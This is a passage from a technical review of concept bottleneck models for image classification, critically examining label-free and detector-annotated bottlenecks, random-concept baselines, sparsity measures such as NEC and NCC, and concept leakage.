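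Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the output neurons of ResNet-50, where the correct name for each neuron is its class name. With 1,000 class names to choose from, the method was right for 95% of the neurons. The similarity measure they prefer isn't differentiable, so it can't guide training. Cos cubed is differentiable and gave the right name for 87% of the same neurons, compared with 16% for plain cosine similarity. The plain version also leaves out the standardization, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from cubing.

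CLIP-Dissect can also name a neuron correctly without any image of the thing it detects. Using only photographs from CIFAR-100, which has no birds, it found the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified the little blue heron neuron from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs, because the neuron's activation and CLIP's score for "little blue heron" rose and fell together across them. A CLIP score therefore measures resemblance to a concept as well as its presence, so a feature trained on such scores can vary considerably across images that all lack the concept.

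### What the last filter checks

After training, Oikarinen and colleagues drop every concept whose feature has a similarity below 0.45 with CLIP's scores on held-out images, to keep the concepts "truthful". They chose this cutoff by hand. The filter doesn't check the feature or the scores against what the images show. Suppose CLIP gives a high score for "long beak" to any photograph taken on a shoreline. A feature that responds to shorelines would match those scores closely and pass. The filter only removes concepts whose CLIP scores the backbone can't reproduce, so it misses any CLIP error that the backbone can reproduce. For the CIFAR datasets, the backbone was itself a CLIP image encoder, so both the features and the scores came from CLIP.

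Park (2026) makes the same objection in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, arguing that the supervision is only as reliable as CLIP, which may not reflect the concepts present in an individual image. Debole and colleagues compared CLIP's output with the human annotations of the bird photographs, after fitting a classifier to turn that output into yes-or-no answers. Precision averaged 0.53 and recall 0.58, which makes CLIP a poor basis for training a feature to mean "long beak".

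*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes a later variant that also predicts where in the image each concept appears. These locations could help a user notice that a "long beak" score comes from the shoreline, but only if the user checks them.

### Accuracy with good and bad concepts

The final step uses Wong and colleagues' elastic net solver to fit a sparse head on the concept scores. Oikarinen and colleagues chose a penalty that leaves 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. In the table, "sparse original" is a head of similar sparsity fit directly on the backbone's unnamed features.

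| Dataset | Concepts | Dense original, % | Sparse original, % | Label-free bottleneck, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 |
| Birds (CUB) | 211 | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 |

The bottleneck is 2.4 points less accurate than the sparse original on ImageNet and 1.7 points less accurate on the bird dataset, but 3 to 7 points more accurate on the other three. Adding names to a sparse head therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on some datasets and improves it on others.

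One reason is that the concept layer restricts the model less than the word "bottleneck" suggests. Only the head is sparse. Each concept score is a weighted mixture of all the backbone's features, so a head with 30 weights per class can still use all of them. On ImageNet, the layer also turns 2,048 features into 4,505 concept scores. A linear layer with more outputs than inputs can preserve all the information in its inputs, regardless of how the outputs are named.

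Oikarinen and colleagues also retrained the model with one filter switched off at a time. With all five filters, the ImageNet model in this experiment was 71.89% accurate. Removing any one of the length, class-name, presence or projection filters left accuracy between 71.88% and 71.93%. Removing the duplicate filter lowered it to 70.90%, but that model was also less sparse than the others. The researchers suspect that the solver performed poorly with that model's 6,515 concepts. On CIFAR-10, every version scored between 86.26% and 86.74%.

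The filters were meant to make explanations readable and reduce the computation needed for training, so no gain in accuracy was expected. Without any filters, the CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 86.56%, slightly higher than with all of them. But its three largest weights for the class "automobile" were for "cars", "car" and "a car", and "bed" had a small positive weight although the dataset contains no beds.

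In another experiment, "Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" replaced GPT-3 with ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that works best with single common words. To look up "great white shark", the method had to split it into "great", "white" and "shark" and collect concepts related to each word. ImageNet accuracy was still 71.52%, but accuracy on the bird dataset fell to 2.19% because ConceptNet could not supply concepts for names like "Groove billed Ani".

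So accuracy drops when there are hardly any usable concepts, but it barely depends on whether the concepts are good. The head is trained only on class labels, so it gives each feature whatever weight helps separate the classes. If the feature labeled "great" happens to be high on sharks, the head can use it, and nothing in its training penalizes the mismatch between the word and the feature. Later comparisons with random and known concepts test this more directly.

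### Ratings from the ten most active images

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk to evaluate the concepts themselves. The first covered all 4,505 concept features of the ImageNet model. Three people rated each feature, judging on a five-point scale whether its phrase described the ten validation images that activated the feature most. For comparison, raters did the same for ResNet-50's 2,048 backbone features, which had been named by CLIP-Dissect. Four of the paper's authors then rated 100 features from each model without knowing which model they came from.

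| | Concept features | Backbone features named by CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd ratings of "agree" or better | 76.4% | 65.2% |
| Average crowd rating, all features | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| Average crowd rating, authors' subset | 3.93 | 3.68 |
| Average author rating, same subset | 3.66 | 3.30 |

The authors gave both models lower ratings than the crowd did, but they also preferred the concept features. The crowd was probably too generous. In a similar study of CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng included some names drawn at random from the word list, which still averaged 2.61 out of 5. A rating near 3 is therefore not much higher than an unrelated name would get.

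The comparison also favors the concept features because they had already passed the 0.45 filter, while the backbone features were unfiltered. Oikarinen and Weng estimate that over a fifth of ResNet-50's neurons have no simple description. A fairer comparison would drop the backbone features that CLIP-Dissect matches worst.

A more basic limitation is that ten images are only 0.02% of the validation set, and they are the kind of image that cos cubed emphasizes in training. As *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out, this design only measures how often the concept is present when the feature is very high. It doesn't show whether the feature misses other images that contain the concept, or what its moderate values mean. A "red head" feature that detects only woodpeckers would get a perfect rating if all ten woodpeckers had red heads, even if it ignored every red-headed duck. When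 Oikarinen and Weng sampled more widely, they found that CLIP-Dissect's names fit the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the name.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured the fit over the whole range. Raters marked which images contained the named concept, and the researchers estimated how strongly its presence correlated with the neuron's activation over the full ImageNet validation set. For 100 random neurons from the same ResNet-50 layer, CLIP-Dissect's names had an average correlation of 0.15 or 0.18, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which may have lowered these figures. Even so, the correlations are low for a method whose names people had agreed with in 65.2% of ratings when they saw only the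 top ten images. The study did not include the label-free bottleneck, so its concept features might do better.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) tested CLIP's scores more directly with LaBo, which has no learned concept layer. GPT-3 writes sentences about each class, another model splits them into short phrases, and an algorithm selects up to 50 phrases per class. CLIP's score for each phrase goes straight into a linear layer, so any mismatch between a phrase and its feature comes from CLIP. For each of the phrases with the largest weights, annotators looked at the ten images that CLIP scored highest and selected those that the phrase described. They selected 14.1% of the images, averaged over 11 datasets.

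This figure can't be compared with the 76.4% above, because judging single images is stricter than rating ten together, and phrases such as "member of the daisy family" are hard to judge by eye. The comparison within LaBo is more useful. Its algorithm favors phrases that separate the classes and cover varied information. When Yang and colleagues instead picked phrases at random from GPT-3's output, the labels fit the images better, with annotators accepting 22.5% of the images, but average accuracy with full training data fell slightly, from 85.7% to 85.1%.

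### Preferences between explanations

The second study by Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues compared explanations of single predictions. Workers saw an image with two lists, each naming the five concepts that contributed most to one model's prediction, and chose the more reasonable explanation. The researchers compared the label-free bottleneck with three other models on 350 images each, with three workers per comparison. For the two models without a concept layer, CLIP-Dissect supplied the concept names.

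Workers preferred the bottleneck to ResNet-50 with its dense head in 64.2% of answers, and to ResNet-50 with a sparse head in 65.2%. After the researchers removed everyone who had given an inconsistent answer, the figures rose to 74.4% and 78.8%. But when both models had concept layers and only one had a sparse head, workers showed little preference.

Oikarinen and colleagues had expected sparsity to help. They suggest that it did not because the sparse and dense heads often have similar top-five lists, and the workers could not see how much of the score each list covered. Five concepts often explain 60–70% of a sparse head's decision but only a few percent of a dense head's. A more complete list may have helped Wong and colleagues' annotators predict a model's output, but it doesn't look more reasonable.

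The study measured plausibility, and its design made it easy for the bottleneck to look plausible. The researchers used only images that all four models classified correctly, and showed only concepts with positive values and positive weights. GPT-3 wrote the concepts from class names, so for a correctly classified poodle, a list containing "long, curly hair" will seem reasonable whether or not the feature detects hair. Workers cited relevance to the image as a reason for their choice about 80% of the time. A harder test would include misclassified images, where an accurate explanation may have to name something that isn't in the image.

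### A second list of concepts

GPT-3's output is partly random, so Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet concepts a second time and repeated the whole procedure. The new list had 4,380 concepts, against 4,523 in the original run (4,505 elsewhere in the paper). Accuracy was almost identical, at 71.89% compared with an average of 71.95%, but the explanations differed. For one photograph, both models used "wipes" and "toiletries", but with different contributions, and other concepts appeared in only one of the two explanations.

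The paper presents this as a sign that the method is robust, which is fair for accuracy. The two explanations need not contradict each other, since each is an exact sum for its own model and a photograph can be described in many ways. But both models use the same backbone and images, so the explanation of why a photograph received its class depends partly on a random draw from GPT-3. The paper shows two such photographs and doesn't measure how much the explanations overlap in general. Even a high overlap would not show that the shared labels are right, because both runs relied on CLIP to define what each phrase means.

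### Diagnosing errors and correcting them

Oikarinen and colleagues sorted the ImageNet model's mistakes into four types, each with its own remedy. Most of these diagnoses depend on the feature labels.

| Source of the error | Remedy | Does the diagnosis need correct feature labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The image's class label is wrong or ambiguous | None | No, a person compares the image with its class |
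| No concept on the list separates the two classes | Add concepts and retrain | Partly, because a feature may carry the missing information under another name |
| A concept score is wrong for this image | Overwrite the score | Yes |
| The concept scores are right but a weight in the head is wrong | Edit the weight | Yes |

A person decides whether a score or a weight is wrong by looking at the photograph and judging whether the high-scoring concepts are present. In one case, the model had misclassified a grasshopper as a cricket, and the researchers chose to edit the weights for "a green color". Suppose that this feature responds to foliage and that the insect was sitting on a leaf. The reviewer would see green in the photograph, accept the score as correct and conclude that the weight was wrong. The edited model would then be more likely to predict "grasshopper" for any insect among leaves,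 including crickets.

The paper's example of overwriting a score is a photograph of a strainer that the model classified as a poke bonnet, a type of hat. The feature "a hat" had a value of 2.70. When the researchers set it to 0, the prediction changed to strainer. Because they had standardized the features, a value of 0 means the average over the training images and does not mean that there is no hat. (For the same reason, when the paper's explanations say "NOT a rosy breast", the feature is only below its average.)

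The label doesn't affect the arithmetic of this correction, but it does affect the decision to make it. The photograph contains no hat, so a feature that detects hats should not be high. But if the feature actually detects domed, woven shapes, 2.70 may have been accurate, and the user would then have deleted good evidence because of a wrong label. The researchers also knew the right answer in advance, and one success doesn't show how often users would improve predictions without knowing it. Park adds that standard concept bottlenecks treat concepts as independent, so a correction changes only one score. If the same mistake had raised a feature for "a brim", that feature would stay high.

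Editing a weight changes the model for every image. The researchers pick a concept that is high on the misclassified image and that, as far as they know, belongs to the true class more than to the predicted one. They raise its weight for the true class by $\Delta w$ and lower its weight for the predicted class by the same amount. If the predicted class leads by $\Delta a$, the concept's value is $z$, and the true class should win by a margin of $b$, the required change is

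$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + b}{2z}$$

For example, if the wrongly predicted class leads the true class by 1.0, the concept value is 2.5 and the margin is 0.5, then $\Delta w$ is 0.3. The true class gains 0.75 and the predicted class loses 0.75, so the true class now leads by 0.5. On another image where the concept is one standard deviation below average, the same edit shifts the difference between the two scores by 0.6 in favor of the class that was wrongly predicted the first time, which can make a correct prediction wrong.

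Oikarinen and colleagues made five such edits, changing ten weights out of 4.5 million. One edit addressed a hamper that the model had classified as a shopping basket. The researchers found that hampers are woven more often than shopping baskets, so they adjusted the weights for "made of rope or string". Together, the edits corrected 38 predictions on the validation set and broke 17. Accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02% overall, and by 4.2 percentage points on the ten classes involved.

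Renaming the features would not change how many predictions an edit corrects. The labels did help the researchers choose which weights to change, and the success of those choices on other images is evidence in the labels' favor. But the researchers used the same validation images to find the edits and measure their effect, and they report five beneficial edits without saying how many they tried. They also didn't test whether another highly active feature, chosen without looking at its name, would have worked as well. For the hamper, one of the five most active concepts was "a fishing net", which nobody would have picked by name.

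## Concepts annotated by an object detector, and the comparison with random concepts

A label-free bottleneck copies CLIP's score for the whole image, so its "long beak" feature need not respond to a beak. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) replaced CLIP with an object detector, which draws a box around each thing it finds. They also measured the accuracy of a bottleneck with meaningless concepts, and later researchers used a similar comparison against VLG-CBM.

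### Boxes as annotations

As in the label-free pipeline, a language model first lists visual features for each class. Srivastava and colleagues then annotate the training images with Grounding DINO, a detector that takes an image and a set of phrases and returns boxes, each with a matching phrase and a confidence score. For each image, they give the detector only the phrases listed for that image's class. They keep boxes with a confidence above 0.15 and drop any phrase that never gets a box, which should remove invisible concepts such as "loud music".

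Each image now has a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each phrase that has a box. A concept layer on top of the backbone learns to predict this row. To use the boxes' locations, the researchers also crop some training images to a single box and label each crop with only that box's phrase. GLM-SAGA then fits a sparse head on the standardized concept scores.

The crops hardly affect accuracy. On the bird photographs, with five concepts per class, the model is 75.73% accurate without crops and 75.83% with a 20% chance of cropping each image. Apart from the crops, each box is used only to mark whether the concept is present in the image as a whole. A feature can therefore learn to predict "long beak" from anything in the photograph that tends to occur with long beaks.

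Srivastava and colleagues tested the bird model on Waterbirds, a dataset that puts the same birds on new backgrounds. The model's accuracy fell from 75.79% to 69.83%, and the accuracy of the standard network without a bottleneck fell from 76.70% to 69.83%. They conclude that the bottleneck generalizes as well as the standard network. But a new background doesn't change a bird's beak or feathers, so a drop of six points suggests that the scores for those concepts also depend on the background, or on traces left by the editing.

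They also compared the detector's boxes with the human annotations of the birds.

| Confidence threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.715 | 0.993 |
| 0.15 | 0.716 | 0.969 |
| 0.20 | 0.712 | 0.871 |

The recall is very high, but precision doesn't improve as the threshold rises. Going by these averages, about three quarters of the detections lost between thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20 were correct, which is no lower than the proportion among those that remained. In this range, the detector's confidence therefore barely predicts whether the attribute is present. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the false detections do little harm, and cite the model's class accuracy and the five images that most activate some of its features. High class accuracy is weak evidence for this, as their own work on random concepts shows.

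### How random features preserve a classifier

Earlier researchers had noticed that randomly chosen concepts become nearly as accurate as carefully chosen ones when there are enough of them. Srivastava and colleagues explain this with a theorem about one class score, $f(z) = w^\top z + b$, which a linear classifier computes from the backbone's $d$ activations $z$. A random bottleneck replaces the activations with $k$ random features. Each is a weighted sum of all the activations, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. A new head then tries to reproduce $f$ from these features. If $E(k)$ is the smallest mean squared error the head can reach, averaged over the random draws, then

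$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2, & k<d\\[4pt] 0, & k\ge d\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction.

In the proof, the $k$ features give the head access to $k$ random directions in a $d$-dimensional space. The head can reproduce only the part of $w$ that lies in the span of those directions. On average, this part accounts for a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, and the missing part adds at most $\lambda_{\max}$ times its squared length to the error. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the directions almost certainly span the whole space, so the head can undo the mixing and compute the original score exactly.

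The ResNet-18 network that Srivastava and colleagues use for birds has $d = 512$. The error is at most 75% of $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ with 128 random features, at most 25% with 384, and zero with 512. Their random baseline for this network has exactly 512 features, so a dense head could match the original classifier on every photograph. The theorem doesn't cover sparse heads, because undoing the mixing generally requires all the features.

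Schmalwasser and colleagues showed in 2026 that far fewer random features can be enough. Suppose the activations always lie in a flat subspace with only $m$ dimensions. Any activation vector is then $a = Uz$, where $z$ now stands for $m$ coordinates and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The random bottleneck outputs $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ is a random matrix with $K \ge m$ rows and $\sigma$ is a reversible function such as tanh. If the original classifier has weights $W_g$, this head reproduces its predictions exactly:

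$$h(c) = \text{softmax}\big(W_g\, U (PU)^{\dagger}\sigma^{-1}(c)\big)$$

From right to left, $\sigma^{-1}$ undoes the tanh and leaves $PUz$. The pseudoinverse $(PU)^\dagger$ then recovers $z$, which is almost always possible because $PU$ has at least as many rows as columns. Multiplying by $U$ restores the activations, and $W_g$ classifies them as before.

If the 512 activations lie in a 60-dimensional subspace, for example, 60 random features are enough for an exact copy. For 60 features, the bound from Srivastava and colleagues would still allow 88% of the maximum error. The results are compatible because the bound assumes that activations vary at least slightly in every direction, whereas the exact copy relies on their staying within a subspace. Real activations are probably somewhere between these cases. Schmalwasser and colleagues also consider activations on a curved surface. The number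 of random features needed then grows linearly with the surface's dimension and only logarithmically with $d$, although recovering the activations may take a nonlinear classifier.

They tested this on CIFAR-100 with a CLIP backbone, using random feature directions and training only the linear head. As they added random features, a decoder could reconstruct the original activations more accurately, and class accuracy approached that of the model without a bottleneck. They then compared these models with ones whose concepts came from GPT-3, the ConceptNet database or Broden, a collection of images with human-annotated concepts. The named concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random features. A bottleneck of that size can therefore match published accuracies even if none of its labels are true.

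### Accuracy with five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues concluded that researchers should compare bottlenecks at the same sparsity. Their measure is the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average count of nonzero head weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \cdots + m_C}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $m_r$ is the number of nonzero weights for class $r$. In the invented head from the first section, woodpecker uses three features and heron uses two, so NEC is 2.5. To reach a target NEC, the researchers take the head on the regularization path with the closest NEC and delete its smallest weights until the average equals the target. They recommend NEC = 5, which lets a person inspect every concept behind a decision.

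They also argue that a small NEC limits leakage. On CIFAR-10, random features reach nearly the best possible accuracy when NEC is large but lose accuracy quickly as NEC shrinks, while VLG-CBM's accuracy barely changes. The table shows accuracy at NEC = 5.

| Dataset | Backbone | Random features, % | Label-free, % | VLG-CBM, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
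| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| Birds (CUB) | CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| Birds (CUB) | ResNet-18, trained on these birds | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

In the first five rows, random features do worst. On CIFAR-100, for instance, the label-free bottleneck beats them by 27 points. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a near tie on the same dataset, but the two results are compatible because they matched the models by total number of features rather than by the number each class uses.

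The last row is a problem for the argument. With the bird-trained backbone, random features reach 68.91% at NEC = 5, less than eight points below the network without a bottleneck. They beat the label-free bottleneck by 15 points, even though its features have names like "a red head". When Srivastava and colleagues average accuracy over six NEC values from 5 to 30, the random features still lead, 73.44% to 69.11%.

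A head with five random features per class can't come close to reproducing the original scores. If all 512 directions mattered equally, the best five random features would capture only about 8% of the squared length of $w$. But the head only has to rank the right species first, and the backbone may have made this easy. A network trained to separate 200 species tends to give photographs of the same species similar activations, so even a random mixture of those activations will have a typical value for each species. The CLIP row supports this explanation, since CLIP wasn't trained specifically on these species and random features on its activations reach only 25.37%. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where random features reach 18.04% with CLIP and 41.49% with a network trained on ImageNet's classes.

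The label-free model may also have had too few features to choose from. It has about 210 concepts for the birds, and the random baseline has 512. NEC counts the features each class uses but not the features available, so it doesn't make the two models fully comparable.

A small NEC therefore reduces the accuracy of meaningless features severely on CLIP but only mildly on the network trained on birds, so an accuracy at NEC = 5 is hard to interpret without a random baseline for the same backbone. VLG-CBM's lead over random features is 32 points on ImageNet with ResNet-50 but only 7 on birds with ResNet-18.

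NEC also puts dense heads at a disadvantage. A dense head connects every concept to every class, so at NEC = 5 it can use only five concepts in total. The largest advantage that Srivastava and colleagues report, 51.09 points, is over LM4CV, a model with a dense head, on CIFAR-100. LM4CV reached 14.64%, about half the accuracy of random features with a sparse head.

The case for a small NEC is stronger when the goal is a complete explanation. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species and counted how many predictions changed:

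| Model | Predictions that changed, % |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM at NEC = 5 | 0.12 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 49.21 |
| LaBo | 81.40 |
| LM4CV | 98.34 |

The 0.12% is almost guaranteed, because most classes in a head with NEC = 5 have about five weights to begin with. The figure for the label-free bottleneck is more informative. The bottleneck's published explanations list the five largest contributions to a decision, and this result suggests that such lists often leave out concepts that determine the prediction. The test ranks concepts by weight, though, while the explanations rank them by contribution on one image. Still, the result extends the finding of Wong and colleagues about truncated dense heads to a head that is already sparse.

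Even a large lead over random features at NEC = 5 doesn't show that the labels are right. With few weights per class, the head needs features that separate the classes well. A feature labelled "long beak" does this better if it detects herons than if it detects long beaks.

### Counting contributions instead of weights

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) gives a way to test how far this problem affects VLG-CBM. It first changes the measure of sparsity, because NEC limits the vocabulary of a model with few classes. With three classes, NEC = 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the entire model. A class with varied images may need more. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field, and only some of the concepts apply to each photograph.

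Their alternative is the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For image $i$ and class $r$, let $u_{k,r}^{(i)}$ be the absolute contribution of concept $k$, that is, its score times its weight without the sign. Sort these contributions from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach a share $\tau$ of their total. NCC is the average count over all $N$ images and $C$ classes:

$$\text{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\min\Big\{\kappa : \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_{(s),r}^{(i)} \ge \tau\sum_{k} u_{k,r}^{(i)}\Big\}$$

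The index $(s)$ marks the $s$-th largest contribution. In the invented woodpecker example, the absolute contributions are 1.8, 0.6 and 0.3, for a total of 2.7. "Red head" and "long beak" together cover 89% of this, so the count is two at $\tau = 0.85$ and three at the $\tau = 0.95$ that De Santis and colleagues use. At $\tau = 1$, every nonzero contribution counts and NCC equals NEC, unless a concept score is exactly zero.

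Under NCC, a class can have many weights as long as few of them matter on any one image. On a seven-class skin lesion dataset, the researchers' own model uses 47 concepts at NCC = 5 and 29 at NEC = 5.

NCC can also make an explanation look more complete than it is, especially when large contributions cancel out. Suppose one concept contributes +5.0 to a class score and another contributes −4.6, for a net effect of +0.4. The 5% of absolute contributions that NCC ignores could then be as large as 0.5, which is more than the net effect of the two concepts.

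### Random words as concepts

To test VLG-CBM on the bird photographs, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept with a random dictionary word preceded by "bird", such as "bird pizza". They kept the number of concepts and their assignments to species, and ran the official code unchanged. The model came close to the original network's 76.67% accuracy at an NCC of only about 1.5, both with these random words and with the real concepts.

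The cause is a shortcut in the annotation. Grounding DINO searches for a phrase only in images of the classes for which the language model listed it. Every other image is labeled 0 without a search. Suppose the language model listed "bird pizza" only for herons, and the detector draws a box on 24 of 30 heron photographs. The training labels are 1 for most herons and 0 for every other bird. The easiest way for a feature to match these labels is to detect herons, and the head then needs only one weight on that feature to classify them.

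As the researchers intended, the word "bird" in each phrase made the detector more likely to draw a box. The word can't explain the accuracy, because every photograph shows a bird and so it doesn't help distinguish the species. This is an extreme case of task leakage, since the true value of "bird pizza" is always "no" and has zero mutual information with the class, while the feature carries nearly all the information needed to identify the class.

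The shortcut can also make a real label false. If the language model lists "red head" for a woodpecker but not for a red-headed duck, all photographs of that duck get a zero for "red head". Training then lowers the feature's score on the duck's red head, although a feature with that label should score high there. When the list assigns a phrase to several species, the feature can learn to detect that group of species instead.

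This casts doubt on the accuracies Srivastava and colleagues report for their model. Its accuracy on birds is 75.79% at NEC = 5 and averages 75.82% between NEC 5 and 30. They present this stability as an advantage, but a set of class detectors would be just as stable. Their random baseline couldn't reveal the problem because its features aren't trained on the annotations that introduce the class information.

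De Santis and colleagues repaired the pipeline by having the detector search for every concept in every image, whatever the image's class. Accuracy fell substantially for both real concepts and random words, and again depended on how many concepts the model could use. With real concepts, the repaired model reached 69.12% at NCC = 5 and averaged 72.25% over six levels from 5 to 30. At low NCC, real concepts gave only slightly higher accuracy than random words.

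The repair is also slow. Searching for every concept in every ImageNet photograph would take about 300 days on one graphics card, so the researchers didn't apply it there.

Without the shortcut, the concept layer has trouble learning the detector's annotations. On test photographs of birds, the area under the ROC curve averages 62%, where 50% is chance, and the worst tenth of the concepts average 46%. Either the detector labels the birds inconsistently or the backbone doesn't carry the information, and these figures don't show which, because the detector also supplied the test annotations. In one example, the repaired model correctly identifies a great grey shrike, a small gray and white songbird, and the three largest contributions in its explanation are "NOT red shoulders", "NOT stocky body" and "NOT large black spider".

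De Santis and colleagues ran the same test on their own design, M-CBM, which takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder and has a multimodal language model annotate them. They annotated the random words without the usual reference pictures, because the pictures could have revealed the original concepts. Real concepts were clearly more accurate than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from an NCC of about 10. The content of the concepts can therefore benefit a head with an NCC of 3 to 5, but with ten or more contributing concepts per decision, accuracy no longer shows whether the annotations mean anything.

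They acknowledge that even a low NCC doesn't eliminate leakage, because models trained on random words are still far more accurate than guessing. With 200 species, guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

### Shuffled annotations

In November 2026, Park tested for leakage by randomly reassigning the concept labels among the training images, so a photograph of a horse might get the labels of a truck. Concepts that usually occur together still did, but they no longer carried any information about the image or its class. Park then retrained the model and measured its class accuracy on normal test images. A model that classifies only by the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing, which gives 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

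| CIFAR-100 model | True labels, % | Shuffled labels, % |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free bottleneck | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Hard bottleneck | 62.0 | 1.0 |
| Park's latent-class bottleneck | 65.5 | 1.0 |

The label-free bottleneck uses CLIP scores as its concept labels, and it was just as accurate when Park shuffled them. With shuffled scores, the concept layer learns 892 essentially arbitrary mixtures of the backbone's activations. The head can still recover the classes from these mixtures, as it can from random features, because it trains on correct class labels.

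The other two models pass only a yes or no for each concept to the head. When the labels are unrelated to the images, the best prediction for a concept is its overall frequency, which is the same for every image, so the head gets no information for distinguishing classes. Park's model, which accounts for concepts that tend to occur together, was slightly more accurate than the label-free one, so restricting the concepts to yes or no didn't have to reduce accuracy.

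The full label-free pipeline would have caught this problem, because its last filter, which Park had to disable for the test, would have removed every shuffled concept. The test shows that class accuracy can't detect meaningless labels and doesn't reflect the filter's benefit.

A good result on this test doesn't mean that the labels are faithful. A yes-or-no feature can still reproduce CLIP's mistakes. The test could also miss the fault in VLG-CBM, where "bird pizza" is a heron detector when the labels aren't shuffled. Shuffling would separate "bird pizza" from the herons, so if the features passed only yes or no to the head, accuracy would fall to chance, as it should for a model with faithful labels. Finding the fault requires replacing the words without changing the class assignments.

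### Whether leakage can be removed

The results on random concepts support part of Espinosa Zarlenga's defense of leakage. He argues that designers can't avoid leakage and should control it instead of trying to eliminate it. Random features show that continuous scores computed from a good network's activations will carry some class information, even if the scores aren't trained. NEC and NCC are ways of controlling leakage, and De Santis and colleagues don't claim that either one removes it.

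Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is about concept lists that leave out something important, such as "scales" for reptiles. A designer with such a list must add the concept, accept the errors or let some information leak. Two of Park's models show no leakage on the shuffled test, and one of them is also the most accurate, but they had 892 concepts to separate 100 classes, so these results don't necessarily refute him.

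Evidence also suggests that uncontrolled leakage does harm. On CIFAR-10, Park replaced 50 of the label-free model's concept scores with values typical of the correct answer, taking CLIP's labels as correct, and accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. In Park's own model, the same number of corrections raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.9%. The label-free head had apparently relied on information in the scores that the corrections erased. This is consistent with Espinosa Zarlenga, who says that a leaky model needs suitable training to respond well to corrections, since the label-free model had no such training.

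Control could also mean making leakage visible. De Santis and colleagues note that some designers add uninterpretable features to the bottleneck to recover lost accuracy. In a sparse head, these features would have their own terms, so a reader might see +1.2 from "green" and +0.7 from an unnamed feature. This is less misleading than a total of +1.9 for "green", though the design doesn't prevent the named features from leaking as well.

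Controlling leakage requires measuring it. The definition compares a feature with the true value of its concept, but bottlenecks with machine-made annotations have no record of the true values. Researchers can instead use random words or shuffled labels to show that a model doesn't need accurate labels, but these tests don't identify which labels are wrong.

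## An image task where the true concepts are known

Researchers who generate their own images know which concepts each image contains, so they can check every feature label. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with Elements, a dataset of synthetic pictures of simple objects such as a red striped square. They built concept layers for the same frozen network in eight ways. With a newly trained head, every version classified at least 99% of the objects correctly. With a head built on the assumption that the feature labels were correct, accuracy ranged from 4% to 100%.

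### Concepts learned from another dataset

Four of the eight versions follow a design that Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) introduced in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. It adds named concepts to an existing network without requiring anyone to annotate the network's training images. For each concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 50 pairs of images with and without it, usually from a separate dataset. They ran these through the frozen network and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The direction that separates the groups is the concept vector $v_k$. A new image with activations $f(x)$ then gets the concept score

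$$\frac{\langle f(x), v_k\rangle}{\lVert v_k\rVert_2^2}$$

and a sparse head classifies the image from these scores. If the network is CLIP, a phrase's text vector can serve as the concept vector, with no example images at all.

In one test, Yuksekgonul and colleagues learned eight concepts, including "blue-whitish veil", from one collection of skin images and used them to detect malignant lesions in another. The area under the ROC curve was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network, and the head's weights agreed with medical knowledge. But the second collection has no concept labels, so neither result shows that the "blue-whitish veil" score still tracks veils there. On CIFAR-100, 170 general-purpose concepts gave 52.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the original network. The researchers suspected that the list lacked concepts for the finer distinctions. Adding a second linear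 head that directly reads the unnamed activations raised accuracy to 68.0%.

Learning concepts from an already trained network has two known weaknesses. Koh and colleagues found that concepts read out of networks trained without them were less accurate than those from a concept bottleneck. In one comparison, the average correlation with the true values was 0.72 instead of 0.84. A concept vector can also respond to more than its label names. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*, and give the example of a "striped" vector that also encodes red. They found that the choice of images without the concept can substantially change what the vector means, and created Elements to study such problems under controlled conditions.

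### The oracle head

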